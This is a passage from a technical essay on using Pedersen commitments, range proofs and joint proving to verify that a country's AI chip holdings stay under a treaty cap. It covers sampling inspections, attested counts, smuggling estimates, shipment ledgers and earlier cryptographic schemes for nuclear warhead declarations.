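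Every term on the right is either public or a public number times a shared one, so each company can compute its share of pq. Addition and multiplication are enough to add binary numbers with carries, because when p and q are bits, the last digit of their sum is p + q − 2pq and the carry is pq. The companies can therefore split each bit of their counts into shares and compute shares of the headroom's bits.

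The companies then build the Bulletproof from their shares. Each company makes a vector commitment to its shares of the bits, and the sum of these commitments is A. Computing the coefficients t₁ and t₂ requires multiplying shared values. After the companies reveal the masked vectors l and r, which are safe to publish, the inner-product argument can proceed as usual.

*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) implements joint proofs about committed values with both Bulletproofs and a version of Groth16. In a realistic application, its protocols were 18 to 55 times faster than an earlier method and needed 0.2% as much communication. The earlier method had to check the opening of every commitment inside the proof.

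Alghazwi and colleagues also recommend splitting a statement so that each part involves only the parties whose data it concerns. Doing this made proving 1.3 to 2 times more efficient. The chip cap statement can be split this way, because each company can prove the range of its own count and only the headroom proof involves everyone.

A company that cheats in the joint computation can make the proof fail, but it can't make the rival accept a total over the cap, because the rival verifies an ordinary Bulletproof. A drawback is that if the country is over the cap, the proof fails and nobody knows how many chips the companies have to remove, whereas a coordinator that knew S could tell them.

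### Merging the companies' own range proofs

The Bulletproofs paper also has a joint protocol, but for a different problem. Each party knows the number inside its own commitment, and the parties want one short proof that all the numbers are in range. In each of three rounds, every party computes its part of the proof from its own number. A *dealer*, who may be one of the parties, adds the parts and returns the next challenge. Bünz and colleagues show that the numbers stay secret if everyone follows the protocol, even if some try to learn more from the messages. Docs.rs' *bulletproofs 4.0.0* documents a Rust library that includes the dealer's role.

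For the five companies, this would replace five 32-bit proofs totalling 3,040 bytes with one of 800 bytes. The single proof doesn't cover the headroom, because none of the five can open D. But a coordinator that knows S and R can join as a sixth party, with D as its commitment, without making the proof longer.

The joint protocol would also be enough if the companies divided the cap among themselves. Suppose the toy companies take quotas of 4, 2 and 2, which add up to the cap of 8. Each subtracts its count commitment from its quota and proves that the result is not negative. The three resulting commitments, 4, 12 and 9, multiply to 432, or 18, the same as D. No one learns the total or has to compute on shared bits. Tari Labs describes a similar approach for jointly owned coins, in which each owner proves the range of an equal part of the amount.

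However, public quotas reveal an upper limit for each company, and a company can exceed its quota while the country is well under the cap. The companies could instead put their quotas in commitments and trade them like hidden payments. A company with unused quota would transfer some to a rival, and only those two would know how much. I expect companies that already trade computing capacity to find this easier to accept than a joint computation, but they would have to negotiate over the unused quota.

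### Two working systems

*Privacy-Preserving Control of Partitioned Energy Resources* (Laufer, Levis and Rajagopal, 2024) describes Weft, a system built for households that each own part of a large battery. The battery's operator needs to know the total power to deliver, but a household's requests could reveal when it charges a car. Each household splits its requests into random shares that add up to the true values, then sends one share to the operator and another to an independent organisation. Each of the two adds up the shares it receives, and combining their sums gives the operator the total.

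Weft also checks two limits for each household. Its power must stay within a permitted range at every moment, and the energy left in its part of the battery must never fall below zero or exceed capacity. Energy is a running sum of power, so the servers can compute shares of it without help. The household proves that both quantities are in range, by one of three methods. For a day's schedule of 5,760 values, they cost the household:

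| Method | Computing time | Memory | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting values into bits | 0.13 s | 105 KB | 723 KB |
| Sorting the values | 0.04 s | 638 KB | 343 KB |
| Bulletproofs on shared values | 34.71 s | 262 MB | 24 KB |

These timings are from a desktop computer. A 64 MHz microcontroller took 4.5 minutes to prove 4,000 values with the first method. In the Bulletproofs version, each server commits to its share, the operator combines the commitments, and the household proves that the combined value is in range.

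The same design could replace the pairwise masks in a chip declaration. Each company would send shares of its count and blinding factor to two servers, without contacting its competitors. But the two servers could read every count if they colluded. Weft's limit checks also assume that all the servers are honest, which a rival state would not accept. The companies would have to publish their commitments so that the rival state could verify the ranges itself. Someone would also have to add the headroom proof, because Weft limits each household and not the total.

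zk-DEAP, a system by Ramanan and colleagues, has no central server. The participants jointly generate an encryption key so that each holds one piece of the private key, and any t of them can decrypt together. Each participant encrypts its number with ElGamal and broadcasts the ciphertext with a Bulletproof. Everyone checks the proofs and combines the ciphertexts, and t participants then decrypt only the sum.

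Someone could cheat by attaching a valid Bulletproof for 34 to an encryption of 100,000. To prevent this, zk-DEAP requires a Schnorr-style proof that the ciphertext and the Bulletproof's commitment contain the same number. It also adds a hash of the ciphertext to the commitment's blinding factor, so the Bulletproof doesn't verify with any other ciphertext.

For numbers from 0 to 255, each participant's package is 924 bytes and takes 2.24 milliseconds to prove and 1.17 milliseconds to verify on one thread of a laptop processor. With 100 participants, each one computes for about 153 milliseconds per round, after a one-time key setup of about a minute.

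A 32-bit range for chip counts would add only 128 bytes to each package. ElGamal decryption requires a search for the total, and Ramanan and colleagues warn that this search becomes an obstacle in their implementation for totals in the millions. But their search takes about as many steps as the square root of the largest possible total, or roughly 2,300 for five 20-bit counts, so it should be fast enough for a treaty.

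zk-DEAP reveals the total to every participant and doesn't prove that it is under a cap. The companies could add Grin's shared Bulletproof, which needs exactly what they would then have: a known total and separate blinding factors.

Collusion is a greater problem, because any t companies can decrypt each rival's count as well as the sum. The system requires an honest majority, which limits t to 3 for five companies, so three of them could read the other two's counts. Anyone who later obtained t pieces of the key could also decrypt all the old filings encrypted with it.

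### If a company refuses to take part

In zk-DEAP with t set to 3, if two of five companies drop out before decryption, the other three can still decrypt the total. If a company never submits a number, the others compute the total without it. That is reasonable for training a model, but under a cap it would reward companies for refusing to submit, because leaving out a company lowers the total. The rival should therefore insist on a commitment from every company on an agreed list.

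With pairwise masks, the coordinator can't compute the total if any company sends nothing. Without company 3's message, it has only 4 + 3 = 7, which still contains the masks 5 and 8. Companies 1 and 2 could reveal those masks, and the coordinator would get 7 − 13 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11, the sum of their two counts. But a dishonest coordinator could ask for the masks after secretly receiving company 3's message. It would then add them to the 10 that company 3 sent and get 23, which is 1 modulo 11, company 3's count. The partial sum wouldn't open D anyway, so the companies should refuse to reveal any masks.

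Joint proving is just as fragile. Alghazwi and colleagues note that most practical multi-party protocols let a dishonest participant abort the computation and deny everyone else the result. So one company could prevent a country that obeys the cap from proving that it does, and the rival would see only that the proof was missing.

Pedersen's original use for these commitments, sharing a secret among several people, offers a way around a late refusal. When each company commits, it also gives shares of its count to independent trustees. Company 1 hides its count of 3 in the line 3 + 2X and gives each trustee the value at a different X. Company 2 uses 2 + 6X, and company 3 uses 1 + 4X:

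| Trustee | From company 1 | From company 2 | From company 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18, or 7 |
| X = 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 19, or 8 |
| X = 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20, or 9 |

A single trustee learns nothing about any count. Any two trustees can extend the summed line to X = 0, where its value is the total, 6. They do the same for the blinding factors and can then make the headroom proof without further help from the companies. Each company also commits to the slopes of its lines, so a trustee can check its shares against the published commitments. Two colluding trustees could recover every count, so a real agreement should have more trustees and a higher threshold.

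This method cannot cover a company that never commits or hands over shares, and its government would have to compel it by law to take part. Until then, the country could count the missing site as holding the most chips it could run. If inspectors agreed that the site's power supply could support at most 400,000 chips, the other four companies could prove that their total was at most 600,000. In the example they hold 505,000, so the country could still show that it was under the cap.

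## From committed numbers to actual chips

An accepted proof shows that a set of committed numbers adds up to no more than the cap. To conclude that the declarant really has no more than K chips, a rival needs six premises:

1. Every facility with covered chips has a commitment in the sum.
2. No commitment understates the count at its facility.
3. No committed count is negative.
4. The sum does not wrap around.
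5. The headroom is not negative.
6. The proof system is sound, which includes correct software and a declarant that doesn't know the logarithm of H.

Let T be the real number of chips and S, as before, the committed total. If every facility is in the sum and no commitment is too low, T is at most S. If the sum doesn't wrap around and the headroom isn't negative, S is at most K. So if all four conditions hold, T is at most K.

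If the proof system is sound, the cryptography establishes premises 3 to 5, but the rival needs outside evidence for premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is the *completeness of the declaration*, which is unrelated to the completeness of a proof system. Premise 2 is a one-sided form of *source integrity*, which requires each committed number to equal the real count. Ruling out understatement is enough, because a declarant that overstates a count only uses up its own headroom. Premise 3 follows from premise 2, since a commitment to −300,000 understates even an empty site, but it is listed separately because a range proof can establish it without a visit.

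Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Suppose a forged proof has a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing, inspectors catch 90% of false counts, and intelligence agencies find 25% of secret sites. A declarant who wants to cheat will then build a secret site, which the rival has a 25% chance of catching.

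### Opening and counting a sample

Inspectors can test the declared counts by opening the commitments for some of the sites and counting the chips there. They should choose the sites only after the declarant has filed, when it can no longer change the numbers.

Suppose a declarant has 40 facilities, has falsified 4 counts, and has to open 8 at random. The chance that inspectors miss all four false counts is

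(32 × 31 × 30 × 29)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.39

so they catch at least one with a probability of about 61%. Other cases work out as follows:

| Sites opened, out of 40 | 1 false count | 2 false counts | 4 false counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 8 | 20% | 36% | 61% |
| 17 | 43% | 68% | 90% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |

A declarant that understands the table will keep all its undeclared chips in one large facility. Random sampling is weak against this, so inspectors should visit the biggest sites more often, because those sites can hold the most undeclared chips.

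Cochinescu calculates that if a lie is worth g and the chance of detection is p, the penalty for a single cheat must exceed g(1 − p)/p to deter it. At a 61% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than about 0.65 times the gain, and at 20%, more than four times the gain. The formula is meant for companies that forfeit a deposit. States don't post deposits, and the value of a secret lead in AI is hard to quantify, but the formula still shows how quickly the required penalty grows as inspections get rarer.

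Every opening reduces the declarant's secrecy. If inspectors open 8 random sites each quarter, they will have seen the counts at about 24 of the 40 sites after a year. Their chance of catching a declarant that has four false counts throughout that year rises to about 98%.

The declarant can reveal less in an inspection by making a separate commitment for each hall in a building. The hall commitments add up to the commitment for the site. Inspectors can then check one hall without learning the count for the rest, but they check fewer chips per visit.

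A range proof can sometimes replace opening a commitment. Suppose facility 5 holds 610,000 chips, but the declarant has committed to 310,000. Satellite images of the cooling equipment lead the rival to believe that the site holds at least 425,000. Anyone can subtract 425,000G from the site's commitment, and the rival can ask for a proof that the resulting committed value is not negative. The declarant can't provide one, because that value is −115,000. A declarant who had honestly committed to 610,000 could provide the proof, which would reveal only what the rival already believed. If an honest declarant couldn't provide the proof because the satellite estimate was wrong, it could open the count and explain.

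Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody moves chips out of a site before they arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes inspecting a random sample of registered chips. If visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved, it would add security cameras and controls on what enters and leaves the building. The declaration gives the number of chips on a fixed date, so an inspector who arrives ten days later needs a record, such as camera footage, of what has moved since.

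### Signed and attested counts

An alternative to visits is for the declarant to have each count signed at its source. Gopalakrishna prefers to put the program that makes the commitment next to the database that holds the real value, and to have the database sign the commitment. For chips, the database would be the site's inventory system. A signature identifies the system or person responsible for the number, but the declarant owns the system and employs the person, so it could still have a false count signed.

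An *enclave*, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, offers somewhat more. It signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that contains a hash of the program. A rival that has approved the counting program can check the hash to confirm that nobody altered the code.

Sending an attestation and a range proof together isn't enough, because a cheat could mix and match. It could run the approved program at a small site, then attach the resulting attestation to a proof about another site. In August 2026 Gopalakrishna described a construction that ties the two together in both directions:

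- The enclave's signed statement includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the rule's version, the verifier's nonce and the action that the proof is meant to authorise.
- The Fiat–Shamir hash for the range proof includes a hash of the enclave's statement.

The same nonce has to appear in both the attestation and the proof. Otherwise a cheat could pair a new attestation with an old proof that was still valid. The organisation that sets the rules also signs the hash of the approved program, so a prover can't substitute a program of its own.

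Gopalakrishna implemented the construction and tested it with a mock authority in place of real enclave hardware. Anyone could derive the mock authority's secret key, so the test version provides no security, but it does show that the steps fit together. The tests also revealed a problem in an early version, where the prover always attached an attestation but the verifier looked for one only when a rule required it. The two sides then computed different hashes, and every proof without such a rule failed. Gopalakrishna fixed this by having the verifier include the attestation in its hash whenever a proof comes with one. A treaty could therefore accept both attested and unattested proofs.

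Even with real hardware, the attestation shows which program made the commitment, but not whether its data was true. A correct program that reads a false inventory will commit to a false count. Gopalakrishna's remedy is an encrypted connection from the enclave to the system of record, so that the computer in between can't change the data. This helps a bank whose records are reliable but whose trading software may be unreliable, but not a rival who distrusts the records themselves.

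If each chip had its own signing key, the program could send every chip a nonce and count the replies instead of relying on the inventory. That count would only be a minimum, because a chip that is switched off, unplugged or in another building doesn't reply, and showing that the total is under a cap requires a maximum.

The declarant also physically possesses the enclave. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's enclave technologies. A government with a laboratory and plenty of time would presumably find more. Attested counts can't replace counting the chips, but they are still worth having because they prevent clerical errors and force a cheat to corrupt either the hardware or the data.

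### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors who sample sites from the declared list will never check a site that isn't on it. If the declarant reports 40 facilities accurately and hides another, inspectors can open all 40 commitments and find every number correct.

Smuggling estimates give some idea of how many chips can escape official notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. If the declarant with 815,000 declared chips secretly had another 466,000, its proof would still pass even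 though its true total would be 281,000 over the cap.

The range is wide because most of the chips are unaccounted for. Indictments and press investigations cover about 157,000. Epoch AI scaled up from such cases by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with 25% as the middle value. Its separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, overlaps substantially with the first. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, says its findings almost certainly understate the volume because they come from six months of government records.

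Smuggling under export controls differs from cheating on a treaty. It is legal to sell these chips inside China, and American inspectors can't search for them there. A treaty could change both. But the cheater would be a government, with more money and better security than a smuggling ring.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a treaty can rely on finding secret data centres. They think it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but smaller ones are too easy to hide among other computers, and developers are getting better at training a model across many sites. Baker and colleagues add that a data centre could be underground, underwater or inside a building that looks like something else. They rely more on potential whistleblowers, because hundreds of employees work on a frontier model and others build and maintain the data centre. A state can reduce that risk by using a small, carefully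 vetted team, which will become easier as AI does more of the work.

Both papers recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities in the world that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and inspectors can watch those far more easily than they can search a continent for chips. The machines these facilities depend on are also traceable.

After a chip leaves the factory, its owner can be required to show where it is. CSET researchers interviewed by Tavenner compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. Only physical inspections and *ping-based* checks met all their criteria. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signed challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most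 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

A ping identifies a chip by a key stored inside it. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key and answer pings from elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by small quirks in its hardware, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A treaty would need this to work for millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

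Governments also track chips in secret. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that American authorities put location trackers in selected shipments of servers, some in the packaging and some inside the machines. The trackers can lead investigators to a hidden site, but they cover only shipments the investigators already suspected.

Since none of these methods finds everything, the parties could leave a margin. If they believed that up to 100,000 chips might escape notice, they could require declared totals to stay under 900,000 and still expect the real total to be under a million. The declarant in the example would pass under either limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar buffer, because a small violation at declared sites and another at undeclared ones can add up to a large one.

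### Checking counts against shipments

The commitments can also help to find missing chips if the chip makers use them too. The following check is derived from the protocol's equations and doesn't come from a published proposal. It closely resembles Cochinescu's supply-chain system, which tests whether a company's declared outputs exceed its inputs.

Each time a maker ships chips to the declarant, it publishes a commitment W to the number. Each time inspectors watch the declarant destroy some, they and the declarant publish a commitment U to that number. If every chip is either retired or at a declared facility, then

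E = (sum of W) − (sum of U) − (sum of V)

is a commitment to zero.

In the toy group, the three facilities hold six chips, and their commitments combine to 4. Suppose a maker shipped seven chips with blinding factor 2, so W is 13 × 9 = 117, which reduces to 2. The declarant has retired one chip with blinding factor 6, so U is 2 × 16 = 32, which reduces to 9. Dividing W by 9 and then by 4 gives E = 9, which is 2H because the copies of G cancel. The declarant uses Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows the coefficient 2, and nobody else learns how many chips it bought, scrapped or kept.

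To do this, the declarant needs the blinding factors from the shipment commitments. The makers can send them, since the declarant already knows how many chips it has bought.

Now suppose the declarant moves one chip from facility 1 to a secret site. It commits truthfully to the two chips that remain, with the same blinding factor, so V₁ is 4 × 12 = 48, which reduces to 2. The facilities' commitments combine to 2, and E becomes 18, which is G + 2H. In a full-sized group, the declarant couldn't prove that E is a multiple of H.

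The parties can even apply the cap to shipments directly. The number

KG − (sum of W) + (sum of U)

is a commitment to the cap minus all the chips that the declarant has received and not retired. In the toy example with a cap of 8, it is 3 × 12 × 9 = 324, or 2, which holds a headroom of 2 with blinding factor 4. A secret site no longer helps the declarant, because a chip counts against the cap wherever it is. The completeness problem moves from a potentially unlimited number of buildings to a short list of factories. The facility counts then serve mainly to show that the declarant still has its chips and hasn't passed them on to somebody else.

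A similar check already happens without cryptography. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, though it acknowledges that none may have reached China. Commitments would have revealed the same gap without Megaspeed or Nvidia publishing either figure.

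Chips burn out, and some will go missing without any wrongdoing, so the declarant can't always prove that E holds exactly zero. It can instead prove that E holds a small number. A 10-bit range proof would allow up to 1,023 missing chips. This limit should apply to the running total since the treaty began, because a fresh allowance every quarter would let the declarant divert about 4,000 chips a year. Retirements need closer scrutiny than shipments. A false retirement lowers the number of chips the declarant must account for, and a range proof won't catch it because the false number is positive. Inspectors therefore have to see the chips destroyed. Chips that the declarant only claims to have lost should still count against the cap.

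**Resale.** Chips often change hands before they reach a data centre. Tavenner describes a typical chain from server manufacturer to distributor to reseller, with an opportunity for smuggling at every step. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

A ledger for banks could record such sales. *zkLedger* (Narula, Vasquez and Virza, 2018) arranges payments in a table with a row for each transaction and a column for each bank. Each cell holds a Pedersen commitment to a negative number for the bank that pays, a positive number for the bank that receives, or zero for any other bank. Outsiders can't tell these commitments apart.

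For chips, the columns would be makers, owners and one for retirements. In the toy group, a maker sells three chips to state A, and state B isn't involved:

| | Maker | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chips | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Blinding factor | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Commitment | 13 | 3 | 13 |

The blinding factors add up to 11, which is 0 modulo 11, so the three commitments should multiply to 1 if no chips have appeared or vanished. They do, since 13 × 3 × 13 = 507, which reduces to 1.

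The rival audits state A by combining all the entries in state A's column. State A can't leave out a purchase, because every row has an entry for state A. It may not know the blinding factors in rows that other parties wrote, so each entry comes with an *audit token* that lets the column's owner prove its total without those factors. Narula and colleagues report that auditors get answers in under 10 milliseconds on a ledger of 100,000 transactions. Rows get longer with each participant, which is a problem with thousands of cloud companies but not with a few dozen states. If the table grew too large, a later system, MiniLedger, could compress old rows while keeping them auditable, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025).

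Narula and colleagues guarantee that a bank can't hide assets, but only if those assets exist solely on the ledger. Chips are physical, so a smuggler can sell one without adding a row to the ledger. The ledger will then still list the chip in the smuggler's column, and the smuggler will have to produce it when inspectors visit.

An owner has a reason to show inspectors too few chips when they check its count against a cap, but too many when they check it against shipments and it has secretly sold some. Smugglers already do the latter. In testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen quoted an investigation which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a criminal case in which employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly used faked documents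 and dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the chips are real and are the ones on the list, and hardware fingerprints would help with this.

The balance also has to cover every owner, not just the states with large holdings. When smugglers bring chips into a country, that country's own books can still balance, because the chips are in neither its recorded purchases nor its declared sites. The gap appears in the books of the original buyer, which may be a reseller in a third country. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites customs data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the ledger left out Malaysian companies, nobody would have to account for the difference.

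A state over its cap could also transfer chips to an ally just before the filing date and take them back afterwards. Narula and colleagues discuss the same trick among banks. Their auditor asks about a specific time, and no bank can backdate a transaction. If the rival picks a date that has already passed, the declarant can't know in advance when to move its chips.

**Collusion between maker and owner.** If a maker ships 100,000 chips but commits to 60,000, and the buyer also declares 60,000, every equation balances and the check misses the other 40,000 chips. Cochinescu acknowledges that comparing records only exposes contradictions, so it can't detect a lie that everyone involved tells.

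The lie would be harder to maintain if the companies that package the chips, supply their memory or build the servers also committed to their own figures. If three such records each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the lie, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But the chances would not be independent if one government could give orders to all the companies. The check is therefore strongest when a state buys from makers in a rival's territory and weakest when it makes its own chips. However good the cryptography is, the rival needs inspectors at the factory to check domestic production.

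The starting balance is also hard to establish, because around 20 million frontier chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Makers could publish commitments to their past sales, but these would not cover later resales. The check would become more useful each year as new chips replaced the old ones.

### Who would notice a missing entry

Cryptocurrency exchanges have to prove that they haven't left out any customers, because leaving one out makes their debts look smaller. They usually do this by letting customers check that they have been included. In an early design by Maxwell and Todd, which Mohamed and Karame summarise, the exchange arranges the balances in a tree. Each branching point holds the sum of the two below it, and the top holds the total. A customer asks for the sums on the path from their own balance to the top and checks that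 they add up. If the exchange has left the customer out, it can't supply a valid path. In *Provisions*, customers check their own commitments in a published list for the same reason.

Supporters of these schemes argued that only a few customers, perhaps 0.05%, need to check. If those customers are a random sample and an exchange omits 10,000 accounts, it has a 99% chance of getting caught. The argument doesn't apply to chips, because a declarant may need to omit only one site.

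It also has problems in its own setting. An exchange may be able to predict which customers never check. Worse, Mohamed and Karame describe an "off-the-books" deal in which a customer, Alice, lets the exchange record her balance as zero. She doesn't complain, the exchange appears solvent, and in return she can withdraw her money before anyone else. Alice takes no risk, because if she begins to doubt the exchange, she can still run the check and claim to be a victim.

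Their remedy, from March 2026, requires customers to sign every change to their balance and auditors to verify the signatures without seeing the amounts. To help the exchange, Alice would have to sign a withdrawal that brings her balance to zero, after which she could no longer claim the money. Customers only have to check the changes they asked for, not every report. Mohamed and Karame's prototype handles 369 updates per second with about 65,000 customers, far more than a chip treaty would need.

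Similar signatures could record changes in chip holdings. The maker and buyer could sign every shipment, both parties every resale, and inspectors every retirement. A declarant's balance would then change only with someone else's agreement.

Alice's incentive is harder to reproduce. She won't sign away her balance because she would lose the money. A declarant loses nothing by signing a count that is too low, since its undeclared chips still work. In effect, the owner of the chips is both the exchange and Alice, so it can make the off-the-books deal without negotiating with anyone.

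The closest equivalent to an independent customer is somebody who knows the true count and might object to a false one. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. With commitments, the declarant could simply give the technicians at each site the opening of that site's commitment, which they could check against the published list. A technician who had installed 610,000 chips would see that 310,000 was wrong. This would also help with secret sites, since a technician could see that the list had no entry for their building. Whether technicians would tell anyone depends on their loyalty and on how well the treaty protected them.

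A technical alternative is to make undeclared chips stop working. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence. If inspectors issued licences only for chips in the declared total, an owner would want every chip counted, just as a customer wants their whole balance counted. A rival could then switch off another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues mention designs that need approval from several parties. They also doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips is secure enough to stop a state from disabling the licensing mechanism. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 per chip.

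## Cryptographic declarations in arms control and AI agreements

Arms control specialists proposed sealed declarations long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) reports that in 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested using cryptographic commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Later proposals mostly concern nuclear warheads, which states are even less willing to list openly.

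### A sealed record for each warhead

*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 US National Academies report on monitoring, addresses a dilemma. States won't exchange detailed lists of their warheads until they trust each other, but exchanging only totals builds little trust because totals are easy to falsify. Meanwhile, both sides keep assembling and dismantling weapons, and they lose the chance to confirm those changes.

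The committee proposed that a state hand over its full list at once, in hashed form. Each weapon gets a record with details such as its serial number, type and location, plus a long random string. The state gives its rival a hash of every record. The rival later picks some of the hashes, receives the matching records and inspects those weapons. The state therefore has to decide whether to lie before it knows which records it will have to open.

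The committee regarded the hash function SHA-1 as sound, but suggested joining the outputs of two or three functions in case someone broke one of them. Researchers have since produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash.

### An escrow that opens one site at a time

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies cryptographic declarations to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start, which North Korea could reasonably see as a target list.

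The escrow uses a *Merkle tree*. North Korea would hash the record for each site, hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash, the root, was left. It would publish only the root. To open one record, it would reveal that record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, so that anyone could recompute the root while the other records stayed sealed.

The hash tree has a place for every point on a map grid, whether or not the point has a site. With points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, the grid for North Korea has 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, for an expected 100 to 200 sites. The path to each point has 18 levels, so an opening needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with a 256-bit hash function. If the United States suspected a particular place, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there. Each record can also contain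 a second sealed layer, so North Korea could confirm that a site was on the list without yet revealing how many warheads were there.

A chip declaration could also use the grid. The declarant would publish a Pedersen commitment to the chip count at every grid point, with a count of 0 at the empty ones. The zeros wouldn't change the total, and the rival could no longer see how many facilities there were. If the rival suspected a building, it could ask the declarant to open the commitment at that point, and a 0 for a building full of AI servers would be strong evidence of cheating. For a country of North Korea's size, the commitments would take up about 5 megabytes. Making the range proof would take a little under an hour, based on scaling up the laptop timings for the original Bulletproofs.

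### A history for each warhead

Perry and Zhukov designed a system that tracks each warhead through its life. Whenever a warhead moves, undergoes maintenance or changes status, its owner fills in a new record with eleven fields, including the time, the place, the operation and the people responsible. The last field is a hash of the warhead's previous record. The owner hashes each field separately with a random number and combines the results in a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment. Because the commitment also hides the link to the previous record, the other side can't tell which commitments belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

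Each commitment comes with a Groth16 proof that the new record validly follows the old one. For example, the time must move forward, and a warhead handed to a rail crew must travel by rail next. Retired American officials who had worked with the US and Russian inventory systems helped make the rules realistic. At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to open chosen fields of chosen records.

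A country sometimes breaks the rules for innocent reasons. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a Russian warhead must complete a rail journey in 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't prove that it followed the rules, so it marks the record as an exception, proves that it did so, and opens the explanation. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission.

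Neither country trusts the other's cryptographic standards, so the system joins the outputs of two hash functions, the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94. To pass off one record as another, a cheat would have to find two different records that have the same hash under both functions. Joining the outputs doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because anything either function leaked about its input would also leak from the joined hash. Philippe and colleagues mention more complex combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the functions has it.

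The system uses data from the inventory databases that both countries already run. Perry and Zhukov argue that these databases are likely to be accurate, because a state with a false one could lose track of a weapon. A warhead's linked history is also harder to fake than a facility's chip count, because an invented record has to fit everything that later happens to the warhead, while a false chip count requires making up only one number.

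The project went further than most such ideas. Its team, at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, consulted the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories, and demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

### Costs, and limits on a hidden total

The table sets the measured costs of one warhead update beside those of the five-facility chip declaration:

| | One warhead update | Chip declaration, five facilities |
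|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The update obeys the treaty rules | The hidden total is at most K |
| Commitments | 79 bytes | 160 bytes |
| Proof | 384 bytes | 800 bytes |
| Time to prove | About 37 minutes | About 45 milliseconds |
| Time to verify | 23 milliseconds | About 4 milliseconds |
| Trusted setup? | Yes | No |

The chip figures are estimates scaled from Gopalakrishna's timings, and the two proofs ran on different machines. Even so, the proving times differ by a factor of about 50,000, which is too much for hardware differences to explain. The warhead proof covers many more rules and must recompute both hash functions inside the proof. Perry and Zhukov cite figures showing that Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, would cut the work by a factor of more than 200 compared with SHA-256 alone. They accepted the slower functions because governments already trust them.

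The system is still practical for the rival, who could verify 10,000 updates in under four minutes. Making that many proofs every day would require about 260 of the test machines running continuously.

None of the three schemes proves a numerical limit on a hidden total. The 2005 proposal reveals the number of weapons through the number of records, unless the state adds dummy records. The North Korean escrow reveals totals only as the sites are opened. The rules Perry and Zhukov list for each country compare each record with the previous one and include no cap. An earlier paper by Glaser and Philippe, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), comes closest in its aims. It offers its scheme as a basis for confirming numerical limits, but the scheme works by opening selected entries and comparing them with what inspectors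 find at a site.

Sealed hashes can't be added, so a state that wanted to prove a cap on hashed counts would normally have to open them or use a general-purpose proof. Such a proof consists of many simple equations, and Perry and Zhukov's machine handled around 12,000 of them per second. Recomputing one SHA-256 hash takes roughly 27,000 equations, so five sealed counts would take about 11 seconds and a hundred about four minutes, well under the 37 minutes. Speed is therefore a weak argument for Pedersen commitments. A better one is that they come with a short proof that needs no trusted setup.

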